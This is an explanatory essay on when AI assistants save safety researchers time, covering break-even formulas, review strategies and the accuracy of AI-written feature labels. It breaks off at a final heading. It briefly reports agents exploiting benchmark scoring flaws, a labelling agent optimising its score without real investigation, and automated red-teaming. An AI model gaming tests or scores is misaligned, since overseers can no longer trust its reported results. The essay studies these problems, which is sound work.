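# When AI assistants become net helpful for AI safety research

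## What does it mean for an AI assistant to be net helpful in safety research?

AI safety research is the study of how to build AI systems that do not cause serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, the work of getting a system to act as its developers and users intend and checking whether it does. In recent years, safety researchers have handed more and more of this work to AI systems, mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text and computer code. A model can answer one question at a time, or it can work as a research agent, which plans steps, runs code and revises its work with little supervision.

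An assistant of either kind is *net helpful* on a task when using it is less of a burden than doing the task by hand to the same standard. That burden includes the time a researcher spends writing instructions and checking and repairing the output. It also includes the damage from uncaught mistakes, which is easy to leave out because it usually comes later.

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that working out how to safely build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may take a huge amount of labour in a short time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. AI assistance could relieve that shortage, but only if it saves researchers more time than they spend checking it.

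### What safety researchers do

Five tasks give a fair idea of the range, and the first is labelling a feature. This task belongs to interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the attempt to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, instead of only observing its output. While a language model processes a sentence, its internal state is a long list of numbers, the activations of its artificial neurons. Reading the neurons one by one doesn't work because each concept spreads over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained to general readers in 2024. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in the model's internal activity, each a particular mixture of neurons, that respond to a recognisable pattern. Anthropic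 found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether it appears in English text, Japanese text or a picture.

The usual tool for finding features is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to split a model's activity into many separate features and then put it back together. Given a list of activations x, the network first computes f = ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b are learned and ReLU turns every negative value into zero. The list f is much longer than x, and each entry gives the strength of one feature at that moment. The network then rebuilds the original as x̂ = Vf + c, where V and c are also learned and the columns of V are the feature directions. Training reduces both the gap between x and x̂ and a penalty on the total size of the entries in f, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024, reissued 2026) describes. The penalty discourages the network from using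 many features at a time, so only a few are active on any given input.

Someone still has to work out what a feature means by reading the snippets of text that activate it and looking for what they share. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives two easy cases. A feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" has to do with mathematics, and one that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve" has to do with misspellings. But a typical sparse autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and studies that inspect features by hand usually stop at around a hundred.

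Even with a complete set of labels, we wouldn't know how the model uses its features. Explaining a *circuit* means working out which components of a model together carry out a particular behaviour, and how. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for Dallas being in Texas, which connected to features for Austin being the capital of Texas. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step. Anthropic estimated that this kind of analysis takes a few hours of human effort per prompt, for prompts of only tens of words.

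Red-teaming is a search for inputs that make a model behave badly. It doesn't require access to the model's internals, and a person can do it by typing prompts. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and formerly at OpenAI, describes an automated version. An auditing agent receives a scenario, for example that the model under test is running a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make that model behave badly. A separate *judge model*, a language model that scores or flags another model's outputs, then scores the conversation.

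Some safety research is mathematics. For example, a researcher might try to prove that when two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, the honest side can always win, given certain assumptions. Reviewing the proof means checking whether each step follows and whether the assumptions hold for any system that anyone would build. A computer can check every step of a *formal proof*, which is written in a language such as Lean, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the theorem is the one the researcher needed to prove.

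A training experiment changes how a model learns and measures what happens. For example, in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic gave a research agent one failure to reduce, such as violating people's privacy. The agent searched the literature, proposed a method and some training data, trained a model, and measured the failure on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Because a fix is not useful if it makes the model much less capable, Anthropic rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. The best method was then tested on a benchmark that had not been used to choose it.

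### What goes on the bill

*Checking time* is the human time needed to decide whether an AI output is right. For a feature label, this is the time spent rereading the snippets and deciding whether the label fits them. A *missed error* is a wrong output that passes review. Suppose an assistant labels a feature "politeness" when it responds to flattery, and a tired reviewer approves the label. Months later, a colleague building a flattery detector searches the labels for the right feature and doesn't find it.

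The *capability threshold* for a task is the level of AI performance above which assistance is net helpful. Below it, the researcher would do better working without the assistant.

"To the same standard" means as well as careful human researchers ordinarily do the work, mistakes included. If a researcher accepts sloppier labels because they came quickly, the task has changed, and the hours saved are not a fair measure of how much the AI helped. No team would label 262,144 features by hand, so for tasks like that the gain from AI is the value of the extra work rather than speed.

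### Why 80% accuracy can save time or waste it

Suppose an assistant labels 100 features and gets 80 right, and that a researcher would need ten minutes to label each feature by hand, or 1,000 minutes in total. (These numbers are made up and leave out the time spent on instructions.) If the researcher can tell a good label from a bad one in one minute, checking takes 100 minutes and redoing the 20 bad labels takes 200, for a total of 300. If checking each label takes nine minutes, because the researcher has to read nearly everything again to be sure, the total rises to 1,100. Using the assistant then takes 100 minutes longer than doing the job by hand, even though its accuracy is still 80%.

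Checking time can outweigh a large difference in accuracy. The job takes 500 minutes with an assistant that gets only 60 labels right but needs one-minute checks, and 950 minutes with one that gets 95 right but needs nine-minute checks. This is why the *break-even success rate*, the share of AI outputs that must be right for assistance to save time, depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. The researcher could skip the checking, but some labels would then be wrong and the researcher wouldn't know which.

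Benchmark accuracy doesn't show any of this because benchmarks come with an answer key, and research mostly doesn't. Kim and colleagues point out that features have no ground-truth explanations, so researchers commonly have one language model write the labels and another score them, and errors in the scoring may go unnoticed. An accuracy figure also treats every error alike, even though code that runs but measures the wrong thing can do far more harm than code that crashes, since nobody can overlook a crash.

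### Why each task has its own threshold

If the threshold depends on checking time, there is no single level of AI ability at which research as a whole becomes worth delegating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, are ones where success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, have no clear criteria for success.

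Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to specify what makes the answer right. Checking is harder on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is unreliable, and Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among them. A second or third hour of checking may help very little on these tasks, because the reviewer can look straight at a mistake and approve of it. An assistant would have to be dependable before anyone checked its work, which is a much stricter requirement than being easy to correct.

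A single project can contain both empirical and conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, considers designing and running experiments the most obvious fit for current AI, but classes choosing what to measure as conceptual research, which has no verifiable signal of progress. Carlsmith makes nearly the same distinction and is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. Purely conceptual work is tested mainly by people thinking about it, which Carlsmith considers a weak test.

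Researchers disagree about how cleanly engineering can be separated from judgement in alignment research. Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research, so automating the engineering would help a great deal even if taste is hard to automate. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that the engineering itself requires judgement. Even in automated red-teaming, somebody or something has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read a transcript and how to present the results. Both claims can be true, because a choice that takes five minutes can spoil a month of experiments, which a count of hours would miss. "Red-teaming" is therefore probably too big a unit for working out a threshold, since finding an attack and deciding what it proves are separate tasks with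 separate checking times.

### Three milestones that people confuse

When the gain is speed, an AI assistant is net helpful if it saves a researcher time on a task, including the time spent checking its output. This is the most modest achievement for an assistant, and the researcher stays in charge of the work. A code autocomplete tool can be net helpful in this sense without ever completing a task alone.

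An agent does a task unsupervised when it carries the work from start to finish without anyone stepping in. It can do this without being net helpful, because checking its work may take longer than doing the work without it. Suppose an agent runs forty experiments overnight and produces a report that takes a week to verify. If the researcher could have done the few experiments that mattered in three days, the agent was not net helpful.

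Matching top human experts across alignment research, a goal known as the "alignment MVP", is far more ambitious than being net helpful. Leike introduced the idea in 2022, borrowing from "minimal viable product", the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike proposed building an AI system aligned enough to speed up alignment research on its more capable successors, so that humans would not have to solve the whole problem themselves. Leike did not think such a system had to be smarter than the best human experts. Carlsmith defines the term more strictly, as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. An assistant could be net helpful for writing code, labelling features and red-teaming, and still fall short of Carlsmith's standard because it has poor judgement about which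 project to start.

Even with an alignment MVP, humans would still need to check the research. Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good.

Leike's plan rested partly on the observation that evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with one. A capability threshold measures whether this is true for a given task, and by how many minutes. Carlsmith cautions that an AI system's output needs more scrutiny than a human colleague's, because people usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right, and such evidence is harder to get for an AI system.

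### From a survey of tools to research agents

In March 2022, when GPT-3 was the available language model, a small team from the AI Safety Camp programme asked 22 alignment researchers how they worked and what tools they wanted. They spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming, though one put coding and debugging at 70–75% of the time spent on interpretability. Many liked the idea of an AI version of a favourite researcher who would comment on their drafts, and one said the biggest bottleneck was not knowing whether an idea was any good. The same project produced a collection and analysis of existing alignment research, described that June in *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022). By mid-2023, OpenAI had announced a more ambitious project, a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. *Superalignment with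 Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview, discusses the team's plan to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. The tools arrived more gradually than that. By Leike's account, people at Anthropic still wrote most of their research code by hand at the start of 2025, and a year later Claude was writing almost all of it and doing most of the reading of transcripts. In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude could develop, try out and analyse its own alignment ideas on a problem in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. The August study then set Claude to work on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Those failures have benchmarks, but Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that measuring whether alignment research has succeeded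 is "enormously challenging".

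## When does checking an AI's work cost more than doing it by hand?

In the simplest case, four numbers decide whether an assistant saves time on a task. Let h be the time the task takes by hand, a the time it takes to write the instructions, v the checking time, and p the share of the assistant's outputs that are right. Suppose the reviewer catches every wrong output and then does the whole task again by hand. The researcher spends a + v whatever happens, and a further h on the share of tasks, 1 − p, where the assistant fails. The expected time per task is

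a + v + (1 − p)h

Working by hand takes h, so the assistant saves time only if its success rate p is greater than the break-even rate, (a + v)/h.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and prompting an assistant to do it takes five minutes. If checking the result takes 20 minutes, the assistant has to be right 42% of the time to save time. If checking takes 50 minutes, it has to be right 92% of the time. If checking takes 55 minutes or more, no success rate is enough, because prompting and checking together take at least an hour.

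### Cheap repairs and missed errors

The rule underestimates how much time the assistant can save, because researchers don't usually throw away a script when one line is wrong. If repairing a bad output takes half as long as doing the task by hand, the expected time with 20-minute checks is 25 + (1 − p) × 30 minutes. Even if the assistant is always wrong (p = 0), this comes to 55 minutes, five fewer than doing the task by hand. Quick repair helps much less when checking is slow. With 50-minute checks, it only lowers the break-even success rate from 92% to 83%, and with 55-minute checks the assistant still saves no time.

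*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models human time in this kind of shared work as proportional to the gap between the accuracy the AI reaches and the accuracy the task requires. The formula has no separate term for the time spent finding where the AI's work falls short, which can be most of the work in research.

In another respect, the rule is too favorable to the assistant, because reviewers miss some errors. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time, checking takes 20 minutes and catches 70% of the errors, and each missed error adds 600 minutes of work later. Out of 100 tasks, the reviewer catches and redoes 14 with errors and misses six. Per task, prompting and checking take 25 minutes, redoing adds an average of 8.4, and missed errors add 36. The total is 69.4 minutes, compared with 60 by hand, and the six missed errors account for more than half of it.

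But people make mistakes too. If work by hand also goes wrong 5% of the time, and each error wastes the same amount of time, the average for work by hand rises to 90 minutes. The average with the AI rises only to 73.6 minutes, because the researcher does by hand only the tasks the assistant failed, so using the assistant is again faster. The answer can therefore depend on the human error rate, which a research team may never have measured.

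Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests reporting the "break-even defect cost", which is how much time a missed error must waste before the assistant stops saving time overall. It equals the time the assistant saves, before counting missed errors, divided by the number of extra errors it lets through. In the paper's example, the assistant saves 26.6 minutes per task before missed errors are counted. If hand work is flawless, the assistant adds six missed errors per 100 tasks and saves time overall only if each one wastes less than about 443 minutes (7.4 hours). If hand work goes wrong 5% of the time, the assistant adds only 1.7 missed errors per 100 tasks, and the limit rises to about 26 hours.

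The measure can make an impressive time saving look quite bad. Lijo applies it to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 30% of the time, but given the extra wrong answers, GPT-4 was worth using only if fixing one took less than about 47 minutes, which is not much longer than doing the whole task without AI.

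### The rule with real review times

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same calculation for office work, using OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, such as law, nursing and accountancy. For 220 of these tasks, experts compared a model's finished work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Doing a task by hand took 404 minutes on average, according to the professionals' own estimates, which other experts validated. Assessing a model's work took 109 minutes, according to the graders' software.

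Their first formula assumes the expert tries the model once, reviews the output and does the task by hand if it falls short. The expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's running time, R is the review time, H is the time to do the task by hand and w is the share of outputs that graders preferred to the professional's. Their second formula assumes the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. If each attempt succeeds with the same chance w, that takes 1/w attempts on average, so the expected time is (M + R)/w. The table gives the resulting speed relative to an expert working alone, so a figure below 1 means that using the model was slower.

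| Model | Preferred to the professional's work | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The break-even success rate here is about 28%, because reviewing an attempt takes a little over a quarter as long as doing the task by hand. This rate doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so repeated attempts save time with a model that is above it and lose time with one that is below it, as happened with GPT-4o.

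GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the professionals did. Including the time spent reviewing and redoing that work, it saved about 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours. The savings in money were slightly larger, with the task becoming 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated tries.

These estimates could be too low. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that an expert redoes the whole task whenever the model's work doesn't beat the professional's. But when other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic". If an expert redid only those, the same formula would give a speedup of around 2.2, though the expert would be accepting worse work than a professional produces. The estimates could also be too high, since they assume that review catches every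 mistake and ignore the harm a catastrophic one could do. They also leave out the time spent writing instructions. Every GDPval prompt includes the task's full context, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut that context down.

The time spent on review limits how much time an AI can save. Lijo points out that if an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each output, and GPT-5 takes 4.5 minutes to produce it, the speedup is only 3.56 times even if every output is successful.

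All four models in the table are now old. In a 2026 update to *GDPval* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, the top model matched or beat the professionals about 74% of the time. Putting 74% into the one-try formula with the old review time gives a speedup of about 1.8, but this is a guess because the update has no new review times. The tasks also aren't safety research. An accountant's spreadsheet comes with a clear brief and an expert who knows what a good one looks like, while many alignment projects lack at least one of these.

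### How long should a reviewer keep checking?

The calculations so far treat checking time as fixed, but a reviewer can decide when to stop. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of having found an existing error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average number of minutes needed to find it. Each additional minute is less likely to reveal the error than the one before. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would prevent less than a minute of expected damage. If a missed error does c minutes of damage and a repair takes R minutes, this happens when the chance that the output still contains an error has fallen to κ/(c − R).

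In the hour-long example, 20 minutes of checking caught 70% of the errors, which makes κ about 17 minutes. The best time to stop checking is then 31 minutes, when about 3% of outputs still contain an undetected error. The longer check reduces the expected total from 69.4 minutes to about 65, which is still more than the 60 minutes it takes to do the work flawlessly by hand.

The assistant's error rate doesn't appear in κ/(c − R), so in this model a more accurate assistant shortens the checking but doesn't change the share of missed errors. That share starts to fall only when the assistant's error rate drops below κ/(c − R), and below that point checking isn't worth the time. This exact result depends on the shape of the search curve, and Lijo finds that it fails for other shapes. The weaker result that holds for any curve is that a reviewer who overrates the assistant checks no more than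 a well-informed one and misses at least as many errors.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, start from a similar cost function. The cost of delegating a task is

C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w

where C_a is the cost of running the AI, C_v(s) the cost of checking with effort s, p_a the AI's success rate, φ(s) the chance of detecting an error and C_w the cost of doing the task by hand. With perfect detection this is the break-even formula again, and a version with cheaper repairs multiplies the last term by a fraction. The worker sets these costs against a personal benefit from success and a personal loss from failure, and chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check.

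In this model, the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A worker does the task by hand, delegates and checks, or delegates without checking, and a tiny change in the worker's ability to spot errors can cause a switch from one to another. The switch is abrupt because of the assumption that the gain from delegating is proportional to the amount delegated. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows faster than the amount delegated, some workers delegate only part of the work and the switch becomes gradual.

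I think their more useful result for a research team concerns who pays.

Delegating to an AI with weak checks can be sensible for a worker who loses little from a failure, even if that failure badly harms the institution. In a safety team, the researcher who saves an afternoon by delegating is often not the one who later builds on the wrong result. A more capable AI can even make results worse, because people who are poor at spotting its errors may be tempted to stop working by hand.

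Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI predictions. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time per case but got 15 cases completely right instead of 17. The AI alone got 14. By the model's estimate, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and should have worked by hand. The 9% rests on a one-case difference, 15 versus 14, so it illustrates the method but is very weak evidence about clinicians.

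Abrupt switching appeared in an experiment on AI reviewers. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check financial briefs containing nine figures, with a prompt that counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. When the prompt gave the true error rate, 96% of the reviews looked up either every figure or none. In another test, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but the prompt gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. Human reviewers may behave differently, since the AI reviewer was following time values given in its prompt, but a team that uses AI reviewers should be careful what it tells them about the quality of the work.

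### What makes checking cheap

Checking takes little effort when something other than the reviewer's judgement exposes the mistake, as a crash does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) expresses this as a formula in which the cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage, times the delay before the truth comes out, divided by the expert's experience. The delay is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. It is also long when the question is whether a safety method will still work on a much more capable model.

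The formula counts the whole period in which an error could remain hidden, not just the minutes spent reading, because somebody is responsible for the outcome throughout. It also includes the price of expertise. A senior researcher may check a result twice as fast as a junior one, but that saves no money if the senior researcher's time costs three times as much. Catalini and colleagues treat a task as safe to hand over only if the AI does it for less than a human would charge and verification fits within a budget. They worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, since people will be tempted to automate those anyway.

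*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang 2026) divides human effort into specifying the task, verifying the output, correcting it and splitting the work into pieces an agent can handle. The effort depends on the task's novelty, which is the share of decisions where the agent can't guess what the human wants, and its verifiability, which is how far a machine can check the result. Routine bug fixes are low in novelty and high in verifiability, so they need almost no human effort. Frontier research is the reverse, so the human has to both explain the task and check the output. A new algorithm with good tests falls in between, because the agent can correct many of its own errors but someone still has to specify what the algorithm should do. In the break-even rule, tests lower *v* and raise *p* but leave *a* largely unchanged.

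Liang also concludes that human effort grows in proportion to the size of a task however good the agent becomes, unless it needs no help at all. As Liang acknowledges, this follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the paper's simulations only calculate what those assumptions imply. A simpler calculation in the same paper is harder to dispute. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time, which is below the 42% needed in the first example above.

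With a formal proof, a computer does nearly all of the step-by-step checking. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested whether language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, could fix real software problems and prove the fixes correct. When a formal specification came with the task, requiring a proof changed the amount of text the agent processed by less than 6%, partly because the agent already used the proof checker when no proof was required. In another setting, the checker used 139 hours of computer time, but computer time is cheap compared with a researcher's. Most of the researcher's time would probably go into the specification.

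Tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases someone thought of. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of a well-known coding benchmark, which found serious faults in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of the 138 tasks that a leading model did not reliably solve. Agents can also exploit flaws in the scoring, as they did in 13.8% of attempts on a benchmark of very long coding tasks. A team that counts passing the tests as success would therefore overestimate p in the formula.

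A small change in format can make checking quick. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) deals with databases of numbers that software has extracted from scientific papers. If each number comes with its paper, page, table cell and original snippet, a reviewer can check it in seconds. An AI-written literature summary that quotes the passage behind each claim should be similarly quick to check, though the quotes would help much less in checking whether the summary left out an important paper.

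### When reviewing is harder than writing

Feng and Liu (2026) argue in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it. The author comes to understand the script while writing it, but a reviewer has to work out what it is meant to do, follow how it does it, and decide whether each oddity is a harmless choice or a bug. This takes more work when there is more reasoning behind each line. Spotting that an analysis leaks test data into training or computes the wrong metric also takes the same expertise as building the analysis.

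Feng and Liu argue this from experience and do not measure it. In GDPval, experts needed only about a quarter of the time it took to do the work to assess the finished product, which is evidence against the claim in general. But those experts were deciding which of two documents was better, with a human professional's version for comparison, and didn't have to certify that every number was right. Feng and Liu's account seems closer to the truth for an experiment whose conclusion depends on forty small decisions in the code.

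A reviewer can sometimes check an AI's work without reconstructing it. Suppose an agent has written a pipeline to detect whether a model behaves differently when it is being watched. The reviewer could run the pipeline on made-up data with a known difference, then on data with no difference, and see whether it reports each correctly. This might take ten minutes, compared with two hours to read every line. The test would catch a metric with the wrong sign, but it wouldn't show whether the experiment's scenarios were realistic.

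### Which outputs should a reviewer check?

With a large batch of outputs, a reviewer can also save time by leaving some unchecked. Imagine 1,000 AI-written labels, 50 of them wrong, with each check taking five minutes and always giving the right answer. A screening model flags 80 labels as suspicious, and 40 of those really are wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

| What the reviewer checks | Minutes | Errors found | Errors left |
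|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 labels | 5,000 | 50 | 0 |
| A random 80 | 400 | about 4 | about 46 |
| The 80 flagged labels | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| The flagged labels and a random 300 of the rest | 1,900 | about 43 | about 7 |

Random sampling is a good way to estimate how many errors there are, but a poor way to find them. Four errors in a random sample of 80 labels suggest an error rate of 5%, with a plausible range from about 1% to 12%. Checking only flagged labels gives no such estimate, because the reviewer never sees what the screening model missed. The method in the last row takes much more work than checking flags alone, and its main benefit is showing that errors remain among the unflagged labels.

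Sampling can also show when it is safe to stop checking. Under a standard statistical rule that Lijo uses, a team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below some limit if it checks about three divided by that limit outputs and finds no errors. For a limit of 1%, that means about 300 checks. This is practical for a team labelling thousands of features, but a team whose agent writes 20 research reports a year would need 15 years to reach 300, and would be using a different model by then.

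An AI's flags save the most when they point to a specific problem. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated the review of US food assistance applications. In one strategy, a statistical model ranked cases by risk and staff searched each case for mistakes. In another, an AI system flagged particular discrepancies, such as a wage that didn't match the payslip. Staff checked these in order of risk before turning to the unflagged cases. The first strategy cost about seven times as much as the second.

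Much of that advantage comes from the simulation's assumptions. It assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes and fixes a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. It also assumes that four out of five flags are correct, which nobody had shown a real system could achieve. Chohlas-Wood reports that the advantage holds across a wide range of other assumptions, so an advantage is believable even if the factor of seven shouldn't be used for planning.

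It also makes sense to check more when the stakes are higher. Bhati recommends independent tests, security checks and review by the code's owner for risky changes, and far less checking for documentation edits. In safety research, the equivalent of a risky change is probably a result that other people will build on, even if the code behind it is short.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) combines flags with random checks in a single procedure. An automatic checker scores each response. The procedure accepts responses with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends those in between to a trusted but expensive check. It also sends a random fraction of the accepted and rejected responses to the same check, and uses the results to adjust the cut-off scores. Without these random checks, the procedure could keep accepting bad responses indefinitely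 if the automatic checker wrongly gave them high scores.

Even in a random audit, reviewers find only the problems they can recognise. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, the AI never flags income from a job that the applicant didn't mention, because nothing in the file indicates it. Similarly, a reviewer who checks only what is in a report will approve one that lacks a control experiment if all its numbers are correct.

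## How accurate are AI-written labels for features inside a model?

Language models began labeling the insides of other language models in May 2023. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 then predicted, from the description alone, how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, so a perfect description would get 1 and a useless one about 0. More than 1,000 descriptions, less than 1% of the total, reached 0.8. OpenAI, where the team worked, acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that people still wrote better ones.

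Researchers have since moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, and the standard labelling tool is now Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Delphi runs about ten million tokens (words and word fragments) of text through the model being studied and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it then takes 40 short snippets that activate the feature, marks the tokens responsible, and asks a language model what the snippets have in common. In one example, the snippets contain "return", "retreat", "regression" and "circle back", and the label describes words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

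The last step is to score the label. A language model is given the label and a mixture of new snippets, only some of which activate the feature. In *detection*, the model identifies which snippets activate it. In *fuzzing*, Delphi marks some tokens in each snippet, and the model judges whether the feature activates on the marked tokens. Random guessing scores about 50% on either test.

The two tests catch different mistakes. A feature might respond to the word "the" only in legal documents but be labeled "the word 'the'". That label would do well on fuzzing, because the marked tokens really are "the", but it would be useless for detection, because nearly every English text contains the word. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 labels on a four-point scale. Both scores loosely tracked the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

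### Nineteen failures in fifty labels

In a project that began in autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne used the simpler method of reading the labels. They took the first 50 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and had Delphi label them using Claude Haiku 4.5. A good label had to cover most of the feature's activations, fit in a sentence or two, hold in edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed at least one of these criteria.

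| Kind of failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that left out a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Described the input when the feature was about the output | 7 | An input pattern, for a feature that anticipates a next word to do with applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
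| Unclear or far too long | 3 | 89 words on day and time markers, for a feature about times in formal event announcements |

The 38% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. Only two labels (4%) were plainly false, and three were correct but hard to use. Whether the other 14 count as errors depends on what the reader wants the label for.

Fifty features is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 52% for 19 out of 50, and about 1% to 13% for 2 out of 50. These intervals reflect only chance in which features were sampled, not how the results might change with a different layer, a larger model or a more lenient reader.

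Parkhamchuk and Payne connect the too-broad and too-narrow labels to a problem with the features themselves. A feature may respond to only some of the texts it seems to be about. They say most interpretable features have this problem, citing *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), but that paper reports a much lower figure. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write new texts resembling the ones that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to half the new texts or fewer. The true share could be higher, since the researchers had already dropped about four-fifths of their original sample, including features too rare to test.

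### Why did the careful labels score worst?

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix the failures. It could write sentences to test a hypothesis, turn a feature up while Gemma generated text, score its own label and try again. They compared it on 27 features with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers, who had much the same tools.

| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
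|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |

(The embedding score uses a small text-comparison model to test whether the label is closer in meaning to activating snippets than to others.)

The experts did barely better than guessing on detection and fuzzing. One feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". A human-written label with exactly this description scored 59% on detection. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

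Parkhamchuk and Payne's explanation is that a feature's strongest activations usually look tidy, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98%, are much messier. The experts also looked at the weaker ones and added qualifications to their labels to cover them. Claude Haiku 4.5, which did the scoring, then had to apply a complicated rule to each snippet, which it did badly.

They take the result as weak evidence that no method can score much higher, because many features may have no clean one-sentence description. That could be true, but such a limit would hold all three methods at about the same level, and the human labels scored 14 to 16 points below the others. A more natural reading is that the score measures how easily a small language model can turn a label into a yes-or-no rule. The human labels may also have been less accurate than they looked. The experts wrote them to meet the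 project's own five criteria, and nobody outside the project judged them.

Human labels don't always score worse than AI labels. They scored higher than GPT-4's in 2023, and Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and a human scored about the same. The instructions were different in this comparison, because they asked people for complete labels when the test rewarded simple ones.

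By contrast, the agent tested four theories about one feature and then rephrased the label 45 times for a 2% gain in score, without investigating further. It rarely used its tool for finding features that affect the output, because finding them didn't raise the score. A short script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi. This is a bad sign for plans to improve labels by training on these scores.

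### What a high score can hide

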